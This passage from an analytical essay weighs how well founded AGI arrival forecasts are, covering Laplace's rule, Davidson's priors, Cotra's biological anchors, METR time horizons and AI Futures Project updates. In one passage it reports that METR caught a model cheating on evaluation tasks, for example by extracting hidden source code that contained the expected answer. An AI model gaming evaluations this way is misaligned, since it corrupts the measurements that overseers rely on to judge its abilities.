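The lack of a theory is just as serious for arrival dates. Their own example is arrival estimates based on the human brain's computing power, and Sarma and colleagues also found those estimates fragile. The scaling laws Amodei relies on are a useful measured regularity, but they don't specify how much computing power is enough for AGI, so nobody can calculate an arrival date of 2030 from them the way an astronomer calculates the date of an eclipse.

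Subjective estimates of arrival dates also differ, though perhaps less wildly. Ord's 20% for transformative AI within five years and the 35% to 65% that Lifland and colleagues give for expert-level AI before 2028 differ by a factor of two or three. The comparison is rough, because the milestones are different and a committed sceptic would give far less than 20%. More importantly, a probability of 20% or 60% is high enough for outcomes to count for or against it before long, whereas it would take an enormous number of outcomes to distinguish a forecaster who gives rare disasters a 1% chance from one who gives them a one-in-a-million chance.

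Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a forecast can be well justified and still not be very informative. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, because the question defined matching human intelligence as passing exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought that passing those exams would be very weak evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

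### What a number adds to a guess

Even if a probability is partly a guess, stating it can be better than avoiding numbers. People who refuse to give numbers still make claims about the future, but in words such as "negligible" or "a real possibility", which different listeners understand differently. Narayanan and Kapoor object that listeners misunderstand numbers too. They mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Experts were bewildered, and Narayanan and Kapoor say her figure is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. But they could notice this only because she gave a number, and they might have agreed with her if she had just said that the risk was small.

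People can also use numbers to work out what they disagree about when there is no good reference class. Suppose one of Ruth's friends gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and a sceptical colleague gives it 5%. Both think it would be important if AI completed a whole research project without help by the end of 2027. The friend thinks this is 80% likely, and would raise his 60% to 70% if it happened and lower it to 20% if it did not. The colleague thinks it is 10% likely, and would raise her 5% to 32% if it happened and lower it to 2% if it did not. They now know that most of their disagreement is about what will happen by the end of 2027, so they can make progress on it before 2030.

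Forecasts about nearly unprecedented events can also be informative. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still publishing articles that ruled out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a single success, chosen because it was impressive, but it shows that forecasters without an obvious reference class may still have evidence, in this case about troop movements and failed talks. The novelty of AGI doesn't settle whether its forecasters have comparable evidence, which depends on what they have observed.

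### Ignorance also counts against confident dismissal

A probability isn't low just because nobody can justify a high one. A person who has no evidence about the ducks isn't entitled to believe or deny that their number is odd. Similarly, someone who argues that AGI is unpredictable and then says that it certainly won't arrive by 2030 has made a forecast of nearly 0%, which needs as much support as a forecast of nearly 100%.

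Narayanan and Kapoor are open to this objection. They say that no one can reliably estimate the risk of extinction, but also that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. The claims about restrictions depend on some view of how large the risk is and what affects it. They promise to defend these claims in a later essay, but they would need a method that their own argument hasn't ruled out.

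Ignorance justifies 50% for the ducks only because there are two possibilities and nothing distinguishes them. For a date, there is no neutral way to divide the probability. Stainforth and colleagues show this with a climate model in which one setting can be described as either the speed at which ice falls through clouds or the time it stays in them. Each is the inverse of the other, so the choice makes no difference to any single run of the model. But researchers get completely different results if they treat all speeds as equally likely than if they treat all times as equally likely.

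The same thing can happen with an AI timeline. Suppose AI will reach some level once its time horizon has doubled twelve more times. To get there within four years, the time horizon must double every four months or faster. A forecaster knows only that a doubling takes between two and twelve months. If she treats every doubling time in that range as equally likely, the chance of four months or less is 20%. But the same range can be written as one to six doublings a year, and if she treats every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance of three or more a year is 60%. The same knowledge gives her either figure, depending on whether she treats times or rates as equally likely. Anyone who presents a figure as what an open-minded person would say without evidence has made a choice like this, perhaps without noticing.

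### Private decisions and public coercion

How much justification a forecast needs also depends on how it will be used. If Ruth turned down the doctorate and AGI didn't come, most of the harm would fall on her, so she can act on a credence that she couldn't defend to a stranger. People choose careers and marry on evidence that wouldn't convince anyone else.

A government that bans the open release of powerful AI models is in a different position, because it imposes the consequences on companies and people who may think the forecast is nonsense. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that officials must be able to explain the probabilities they act on. They don't object to private use of the same estimates, and they accept that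 a government may rely on weaker forecasts for lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption.

The principle is attractive but hard to apply consistently. Reasonable people can reject almost any forecast about a war or a pandemic, yet governments still have to decide how to prepare. If a danger is real, a government that does nothing exposes people to it without their consent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That may be so, but it is a political claim, and someone could accept it and still think AGI by 2030 is 80% likely.

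Whether a belief fits the evidence is separate from whether it is wise to hold it or act on it. Feldman and Conee illustrate this with Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing another woman. Believing it would lead her to behave in ways that would end a marriage she is better off keeping. So it is prudent for her not to believe it, but that doesn't weaken the evidence. Similarly, a forecast of AGI may be too weak to support a law and still be the best estimate available to someone who has to plan her next four years.

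### An eclipse, an asteroid, the climate and aliens

Astronomers predict a total solar eclipse across the United States on 12 August 2045. That is three years later than the median date for machine intelligence in AI Impacts' latest survey. Few people doubt the eclipse prediction, because astronomers have a long record of successful predictions, a precise theory of how the Earth and the Moon move, and no reason to expect either body to behave differently before then.

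Scientists have much less data on large asteroid impacts, since no human has ever seen one that threatened civilisation, but they can still estimate the probability of one. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Scientists extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed, then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. So a probability can be justified even for an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system.

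Climate projections are harder to judge, and they are the closest of these cases to AI timelines. Weather forecasters can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather and correct their models. Stainforth and colleagues point out that climate scientists cannot do this for a projection several decades ahead. Greenhouse gases will be at levels for which there are no precise observations, and scientists will have replaced the model long before anyone can check its projection. A model that fails to reproduce the past climate has a fault, but success gives only limited confidence because the model's makers used information about the past to build it.

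Stainforth and colleagues thought that confidence in climate projections could come from understanding the physical processes, and from agreement between models that rest on very different assumptions. Projections of the average global temperature did well by this standard, because simple calculations of the energy entering and leaving the Earth supported the complex models' results. Regional projections did badly. When researchers ran 408 versions of one model with doubled carbon dioxide, the change in winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from a 28% fall to a 20% rise. Stainforth and colleagues warned against reading probabilities from the shape of that spread, because it depended on which versions researchers had chosen to run. They treated it as a range of possibilities that better research would probably widen.

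AI forecasters also extend their models into conditions nobody has observed and replace them before the predicted date arrives. The AI Futures Project found fault with its own model in less than three months. Compared with climate scientists, AI forecasters are at a disadvantage because they have no equivalent of the physics that explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they can test some predictions sooner. A climate scientist may wait decades for a clear result, while a forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 is also predicting large changes in the next year or two.

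The 80% forecast of an alien landing is the weakest case because no observation led to that figure, and so no observation could correct it. A lack of precedent alone doesn't make a forecast weak. If several observatories reported an object slowing down as it approached the Earth, a landing would still be unprecedented, but a forecast of one would deserve attention.

### A graded test

These cases suggest three things to ask about a prediction whose outcome is still unknown. The first is whether the forecaster has reasons that would move the date if they changed. If she would say 2030 whatever happened to AI research, then AI research isn't what her date is based on. The second is whether the forecast has consequences that people can check before the date itself. The third is whether other people can trace the figure to its sources and examine them. Predictions meet these conditions to different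 degrees:

| Prediction | What would move it | What people can check earlier | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse in August 2045 | An error in the measured motion of the Earth or the Moon | Every eclipse before then | Laws of motion and published tables |
| Large asteroid impact this century | A better count of smaller impacts | The rate of small impacts | Observations, physics and nuclear tests |
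| Global temperature in 2100 | A new estimate of how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet | Warming so far | Physics, records and published models |
| AGI by the end of 2030 | A change in the pace of AI progress | What AI can do each year | Anything from a published model to hearsay |
| Aliens within ten years, at 80% | Nothing | Nothing | The speaker |

AGI's row is the least definite because people reach the same date in very different ways. Suppose Ruth has two friends, Omar and Lena. Omar gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance because AI's time horizon has been doubling every few months, and he can show Ruth the measurements he used. He would drop to 25% if the doubling time rose to eight months, and he expects AI to complete month-long projects by the end of 2027. Lena gives AGI by 2030 a 90% chance because everyone at her company expects it. When Ruth asks what would change Lena's mind,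 Lena replies that even a slowdown would only mean a breakthrough was coming. Lena may turn out to be right, but her forecast is not much better founded than the one about the aliens.

A forecast can do well on all three questions and still be bad. An astrologer's dates depend on the positions of the planets, which anyone can look up, and many of her predictions are easy to check, but they don't come true more often than chance would allow. The results of the checks therefore matter as well as whether checks are possible. The questions also help Ruth decide how much weight to give Omar's figure, but not whether it should have been 60% or 40%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly rates its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's probability. *Climate Change Assessments* examines how people should use such ratings to make decisions. A new study should change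 a 20% estimate much more if someone guessed it than if it came from a long series of measurements.

Sceptics have to answer the same questions. A colleague who tells Ruth that AGI is at least fifty years away should be able to name something AI won't do by 2028, and say how much she would lower her estimate if AI did it.

Ruth's own 80% is weakly justified at the moment. She would change it if her friends changed their minds, but she couldn't name a development in AI that would change it, and it rests on the word of five people. Their word is evidence, so her belief has some basis. How good that evidence is depends on whether she has been listening to people like Omar or people like Lena, and she can start to find out by asking each of the five what would change their predicted date.

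## Finding out how much of the date rests on data

Suppose one of Ruth's friends answers her with a calculation. She can list its inputs, mark each as measured or assumed, and then change the assumed ones to see how far the date moves. People have used three main kinds of calculation to estimate when AGI will arrive. One counts the years people have tried and failed to build it, another compares the computing power it would need with the power available, and a third extends a trend in what AI can do.

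### Counting the years without AGI

The sceptical colleague who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance could defend that figure without knowing anything about AI. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so they have been trying to build AGI for 70 years without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record like this into a probability. He used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

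Laplace's rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, every value of that chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding, as if the observer had also seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It therefore fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), the attempt after it fails with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions for the next k attempts, nearly everything cancels, and the chance that they all fail is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The chance of at least one success is what remains:

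k / (n + k + 1)

With 70 years of failure and four years to go, that is 4/75, or about 5%.

The only observation in this calculation is that AGI has not arrived. The colleague assumed that the attempt began in 1956. Someone else could argue that nobody had a real chance until about 2000, when a computer with the power of a human brain became affordable. That leaves 26 years of failure and makes the chance 4/31, or 13%. Davidson (2021) varied the starting year in the same way in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 when counting from 1956, 7% from 1800 and 43% from 2000.

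The colleague also assumed that each calendar year counts as one attempt. Counting months instead changes her answer very little, but counting researchers' work changes it a lot, because the field has grown so fast. If researchers do as much work in the next four years as they did in the past 70, those four years contain as many attempts as the past 70, and the rule gives about a 50% chance of success in that time. When Davidson varied the unit, his answer for 2036 ranged from 14% to 71%. The highest figure came from counting each year of one researcher's work as an attempt.

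He thinks the rule has a worse fault. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Nobody who knows how long ambitious research takes would accept that, and a calculation that starts out far too hopeful is still too hopeful after 70 failures. So Davidson replaces the 50% with a "first-trial probability", which expresses how hard the problem looked at the outset. If that probability is 1/N, a simple version of his method gives:

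k / (N + n + k − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice is 300, which reduces the colleague's 5% to about 1%. He considers anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable, which gives a range from 2.3% at 100 to 0.4% at 1,000.

To choose N, he looked at reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build. He found 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reader could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He then combined versions that count years, researchers' work and computing power, using weights he set by intuition, and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%. Other choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

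A reader's comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, objected that a "first trial" of building AGI isn't a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Davidson can partly answer this. A forecaster can start from a longer period, such as a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years of effort, and work out the first-trial probability from that. Whether a trial lasts a month or a year then makes almost no difference, but the forecaster still needs a basis for the 10%.

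Davidson's method also shows that past failure is weak evidence. If the chance of success starts at 1 in 300 a year, seventy years of failure reduce it only to 1 in 370. Most of the colleague's pessimism would then come from her view of how hard AGI looked in 1956, and she would have to defend that view.

The calculation leaves out nearly everything people have learned about AI. Davidson asks his readers to imagine going into isolation in 1956 and hearing only once a year how much research people had done and that AGI had not arrived. They wouldn't know whether computers had just learned to play draughts or were writing most of a company's code. Ruth can therefore use her figure as a starting point for Bayes' rule but not as a final answer. To get from 5% to her original 20%, the rest of the evidence has to be between four and five times as probable if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't.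 If she starts from 1%, it has to be about 25 times as probable.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to use some of that missing evidence. Her report for Open Philanthropy, *Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI and when anyone would be able to afford it. Training GPT-3, the largest AI model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications).

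Nobody could measure how much computing power AGI would need, so Cotra estimated it from comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Several started from the computing power of a human brain and differed in whether the AI had to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Another added up the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, though she counted only nematode worms because all the other animals together made so little difference. She took a weighted average of the anchors and compared it with the expected growth in computing power, which gave a date of around 2050.

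Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) and found that most of its assumptions had held. Progress in AI came mainly from building bigger data centres, and Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Her main error was to assume that algorithms would become only about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI later estimated the figure at about 200%.

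A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3, counting gains in algorithmic efficiency as extra computing power. According to Alexander, Cotra forecast that effective computation would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while the measured factor was 10.7. Without the algorithmic gains, her forecast is a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the measured factor is 3.6.

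| Inputs | Computing power, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Trillionfold increase after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 22 years (2042) |
| Computing power corrected | 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 18 years (2038) |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8 times | 3 times | 13 years (2033) |
| Both corrected | 3.6 times | 3 times | 12 years (2032) |

Cotra's actual date was later than 2042, partly because she expected the growth in spending to slow. But in the table, correcting the figure for algorithms alone removes nine of the ten years. Davidson built a later version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up its own development. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's figures into that version, the forecast moved from 2043 to about 2030.

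Cotra started her estimate of algorithmic progress from data on six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She then lowered this rate because she thought people improve faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly than on a broad goal like AGI. The measured rate was already too slow for AI as a whole, and her adjustment lowered it further. Alexander explains that efficiency improves slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and far faster at the frontier. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main component.

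Her critics concentrated on the anchors based on brains and worms, which affect the date less than they seem to. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and Alexander says that a model using only a human brain and tasks of hours to days gives almost the same date. When computation grows fast, even a large error in the requirement changes the date little. If effective computation grows 10.7 times a year, needing a thousand times more of it delays AGI by about three years. If it grew only 1.5 times a year, the same error would delay AGI by 17 years. An uncertain requirement therefore changes the date most when growth is slow, which helps to explain why Sarma and colleagues found such models so fragile.

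The blogger nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, and he mentioned the algorithms only briefly. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had entered some important inputs as single values instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast, so it would have misled a reader who trusted its probabilities, even if she ignored its central date.

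The corrected model can't be judged reliable just because its date, 2030, is close to what many forecasters expect, since those forecasts could all be wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that these models also rest on an undemonstrated assumption that brain-equivalent computation is enough for AGI. Better data on computing power and algorithms cannot settle whether that assumption is true.

### Extending METR's time horizons

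Omar's forecast starts from METR's time horizons and does not involve brains. A time horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by giving the AI software tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models going back to 2019.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose AI could do the work Omar has in mind once its time horizon reached 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Getting from 12 hours to 2,000 takes about 7.4 doublings. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days using models since 2024, and about 196 days using all models since 2019. AI would reach 2,000 hours in November 2027 at the faster rate, after about 1.8 years, and in January 2030 at the slower rate, after almost four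 years.

Both rates are measurements, but choosing between them means judging which past years the future will resemble. Choosing different years gives another rate. Greenblatt, writing in August 2025, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year and 185 days for the year before. At 135 days per doubling, AI would reach 2,000 hours in October 2028.

The target and the success rate are also choices. An employee who failed at half of her year-long projects might lose her job, so Omar could require 80% instead of 50%. At an 80% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of only about an hour, which adds 3.6 doublings. The table assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate.

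| What the AI must complete | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks (160 hours), half the time | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| One-year tasks (2,000 hours), half the time | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Ten-year tasks (20,000 hours), half the time | September 2028 | November 2031 |
| One-year tasks (2,000 hours), 80% of the time | October 2028 | December 2031 |

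A tenfold increase in the target adds only 3.3 doublings, so Omar can be vague about the target and still predict the date to within a few years, though predicting a particular year is harder.

The measurements also stop long before any of these targets. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that length, and it has few long ones. In January it raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated, because the best models already succeed at most of it. When a model rarely fails, a few results on the longest tasks largely determine the estimate, and METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. Omar's calculation covers 7.4 doublings,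 and less than half of one lies below 16 hours.

Cheating makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

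METR has since relied more on other evidence. In September, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. So the lack of a reliable number above 16 hours is not evidence that progress has stopped, but it means Omar cannot check his trend where he most needs to.

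METR's test also may not reflect real work, because METR needs tasks that it can mark as passed or failed, and real work is often less clear-cut. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the METR trend implies. He also finds that the length of task AI can do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

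If real tasks were ten times harder for AI than test tasks of the same length, Omar would need another 3.3 doublings, which take between ten months and almost two years. If ability in real work is also growing more slowly, as Naam argues, the delay gets longer the further ahead Omar looks. Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable detail. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace is compatible with his, since the two concern different companies and measures. But his evidence is still a good reason not to treat 2,000 hours on METR's test as a year of a researcher's work.

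### How the AI Futures Project chose its inputs

The AI Futures Project has done the most detailed work on turning time horizons into dates. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The project's original model took the time horizon of such an AI as an input, which the researchers had to guess because nobody has ever seen one.

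AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much such guesses can change. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. In April he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, after METR revised its test and newer models continued the fast trend. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

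A rough calculation suggests that most of the change in the date came from the faster trend, which is based on measurements. Starting from one hour at 80%, it takes 11 doublings to reach a working year. These take 60 months at 5.5 months each and 44 months at four months each, so the faster trend brings the date forward by 16 months. Reducing the target from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The change of target was a reaction to one impressive model, and no test could have shown whether one year or three was correct.

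By August the authors had become more critical of this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says they don't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If an AI handled tasks of every length as well as people do, its time horizon might be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before.

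This assumption has large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. AI's time horizon then grows from 12 hours to 2,000 in about 22 months, compared with 30 months at a steady rate, and it passes every finite length within 40 months. A speed-up of 10% per doubling would be hard to detect in the data so far, yet it determines whether the horizon reaches a century in a few years or much later.

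The authors therefore added two other methods. The first extends the growth of AI companies' revenue, but it also requires a guess about how much a company would be earning when it built an Automated Coder. They give the most weight to the second, which uses the speed-up that AI gives human programmers. A simple version subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that this number doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the number was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The number must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

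Ruth can test this forecast by changing one input at a time:

| Input changed | New value and where it comes from | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up | 1.04 times, the lowest figure from a METR study | April 2030 |
| Present speed-up | 4 times, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months, from Anthropic's surveys after a correction | November 2027 |
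| Final speed-up | 32 times, from the group's full model | September 2028 |

The most important input is how much AI helps programmers today. Researchers can measure this in principle, but existing estimates differ widely. METR thought its own study underestimated the effect, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk working without it. The staff survey may overestimate it. A better study of today's programmers would therefore improve this forecast more than another argument about the final speed-up.

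All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the same authors chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had built the methods from unrelated evidence. The authors acknowledge that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the results of the simple speed-up model before setting his inputs for the full one.

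They also adjusted the results by judgement. Brendan Halstead, another author, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model. He thought this was too confident and reduced it to 60%, partly to allow for problems nobody had thought of. The reduction was sensible, since Cotra's probabilities were too narrow for a similar reason, but no data determined its size.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace prompted the November update, which moved the other authors' dates as well as Lifland's. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expect such an AI in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

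METR's doubling is a central estimate, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace possible. If a milestone was four years away at the old pace in December 2026, it would arrive in January 2030 at 1.3 times that pace, at the end of 2028 at twice the pace, and in spring 2028 at three times the pace. METR also warned that its figure may exaggerate the improvement because it comes from tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But the figure could be too low for future progress if AI takes over more of the research. METR found no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this.

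Mowshowitz thinks that the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of AI replacing human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

### Changing each assumption within its range

Ruth can use the same procedure, called sensitivity analysis, on any friend's calculation. For each input, she asks for the lowest and highest values the friend considers plausible, and works out the date for each. If the date hardly moves, she can stop arguing about that input, even if it looks strange. If it moves by years, she needs to know whether someone measured the input or chose it. It helps to agree on the ranges before anyone sees the results, because people are tempted to reject a value that gives a date they don't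 believe.

Changing one input at a time can make a forecast look firmer than it is, because several inputs may be wrong in the same direction. Cotra's smaller errors all made her date later, adding to the large one. Ruth should therefore also change several inputs together. If Omar accepts both of METR's doubling times, a target of either one year or ten, and a success rate of either 50% or 80%, there are eight combinations, with dates from November 2027 to October 2033. Five of the eight dates (63%) fall before the end of 2030, which is very close to the 60% Omar gave.

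That apparent support for his figure depends on which values he tried. If he replaces the ten-year target with a one-month target, the share of dates before the end of 2030 rises to seven of eight, or 88%. Stainforth and colleagues' warning about the spread of climate models applies here too. To turn the eight dates into a probability, Omar has to say how likely he thinks each combination is and defend those weights.

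All eight combinations also share assumptions that Omar never varied. They assume that the trend will continue, although Sarma and colleagues point out that no extrapolation can predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They also assume that an AI with a long enough time horizon on software tasks can do whatever he means by AGI. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that at least one of these assumptions is false, and that in that case AGI would not arrive by 2030, his 63% falls to 44%.

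## Testing a forecast on what has already happened

Nobody can check Omar's 44% until 2030, but his reasoning also implies predictions for earlier years, such as how well AI should write software in 2026 and how much AI companies should be earning. Ruth can compare these predictions with what happened. She learns more from a correct one if it would have been unlikely had Omar been wrong about 2030.

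### What a success is worth

Suppose Omar predicted in January that an AI would pass a certain engineering exam by December, and one has. Ruth thinks this had a 70% chance of happening if AGI is coming by the end of 2030, and a 50% chance if it isn't, since AI could pass the exam and then improve slowly for decades. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.5, or 1.4. Her odds on AGI by then rise from 1:4 to 1.4:4, so her credence rises from 20% to only 26%. A failure would have lowered it to 13%. To get from 20% to above 80%, she would need nine independent successes like this one and no failures.

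Ruth learns more from a prediction that the rival views disagree about. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of completing month-long projects by the end of 2027 if AGI is coming by 2030, but only a 40% chance if it isn't. Success would raise her probability of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 36%, and failure would lower it to 4%. Failure changes the odds more, because AI that can't do a month's work in 2027 is unlikely to do everything by 2030, whereas success may still leave AI a long way from AGI.

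She learns almost nothing from a forecast's success if everybody expected it. She also learns little if the forecaster used the result to make the forecast, and the same is true of climate models. Omar chose his doubling time to fit METR's measurements up to January 2026, so only later models can test his curve.

### Grading many predictions at once

A scoring rule can give a single grade to someone who has given probabilities for many events. Forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

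Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real credence. Someone who is 70% confident expects a Brier score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%. The rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize false certainty. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which she can make up for on other questions, but an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule.

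Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official ratings of the danger from its models in cybersecurity, in weapons such as biological ones, and in acting autonomously. Epoch AI reports median answers of 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score works out at 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Most of that 0.26 comes from the weapons question. With only three questions, one surprise can make a good forecaster score worse than someone who always answers 50%, so such a short record is weak evidence of skill.

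### The older record and its famous successes

Predictions of when AI would match people have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them, published by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala in 2015, which found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". If the experts had known something useful about the date, their predictions ought to have looked different from everyone else's, though a prediction can resemble failed ones and still be true. Sarma and colleagues add that people made most of these predictions informally, about vague targets, and that nobody tracked them systematically. The finding is therefore a good reason to give little weight to an expert's date when nothing else supports it. It counts less against a forecast based on a measured trend, which has to be judged on how well such trends have held.

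Some individual forecasts have done much better. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo's blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got nearly all of it right. Among the exceptions, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

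This is evidence that Kokotajlo understood something about AI that most people in 2021 did not, but it is weaker than it looks. The judge, Scott Alexander, is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. Many people also publish predictions, and readers mostly hear about the ones that came true. If a thousand people each had a 1% chance of succeeding like this by luck alone, about ten of them would.

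A list that includes the failures gives a fairer impression. *2025 in AI predictions* grades public statements about that year. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, which the list marks as mostly false. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Neither happened. The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, which isn't terrible for one question. Musk gave no number, so his prediction can't be scored this way.

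### How AI 2027 did in its first year

*AI 2027* contained many predictions with numbers and dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared the pace of each quantity with the scenario, where 1 means progress matched it and 0.5 means progress was half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

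The predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score by then was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. A leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

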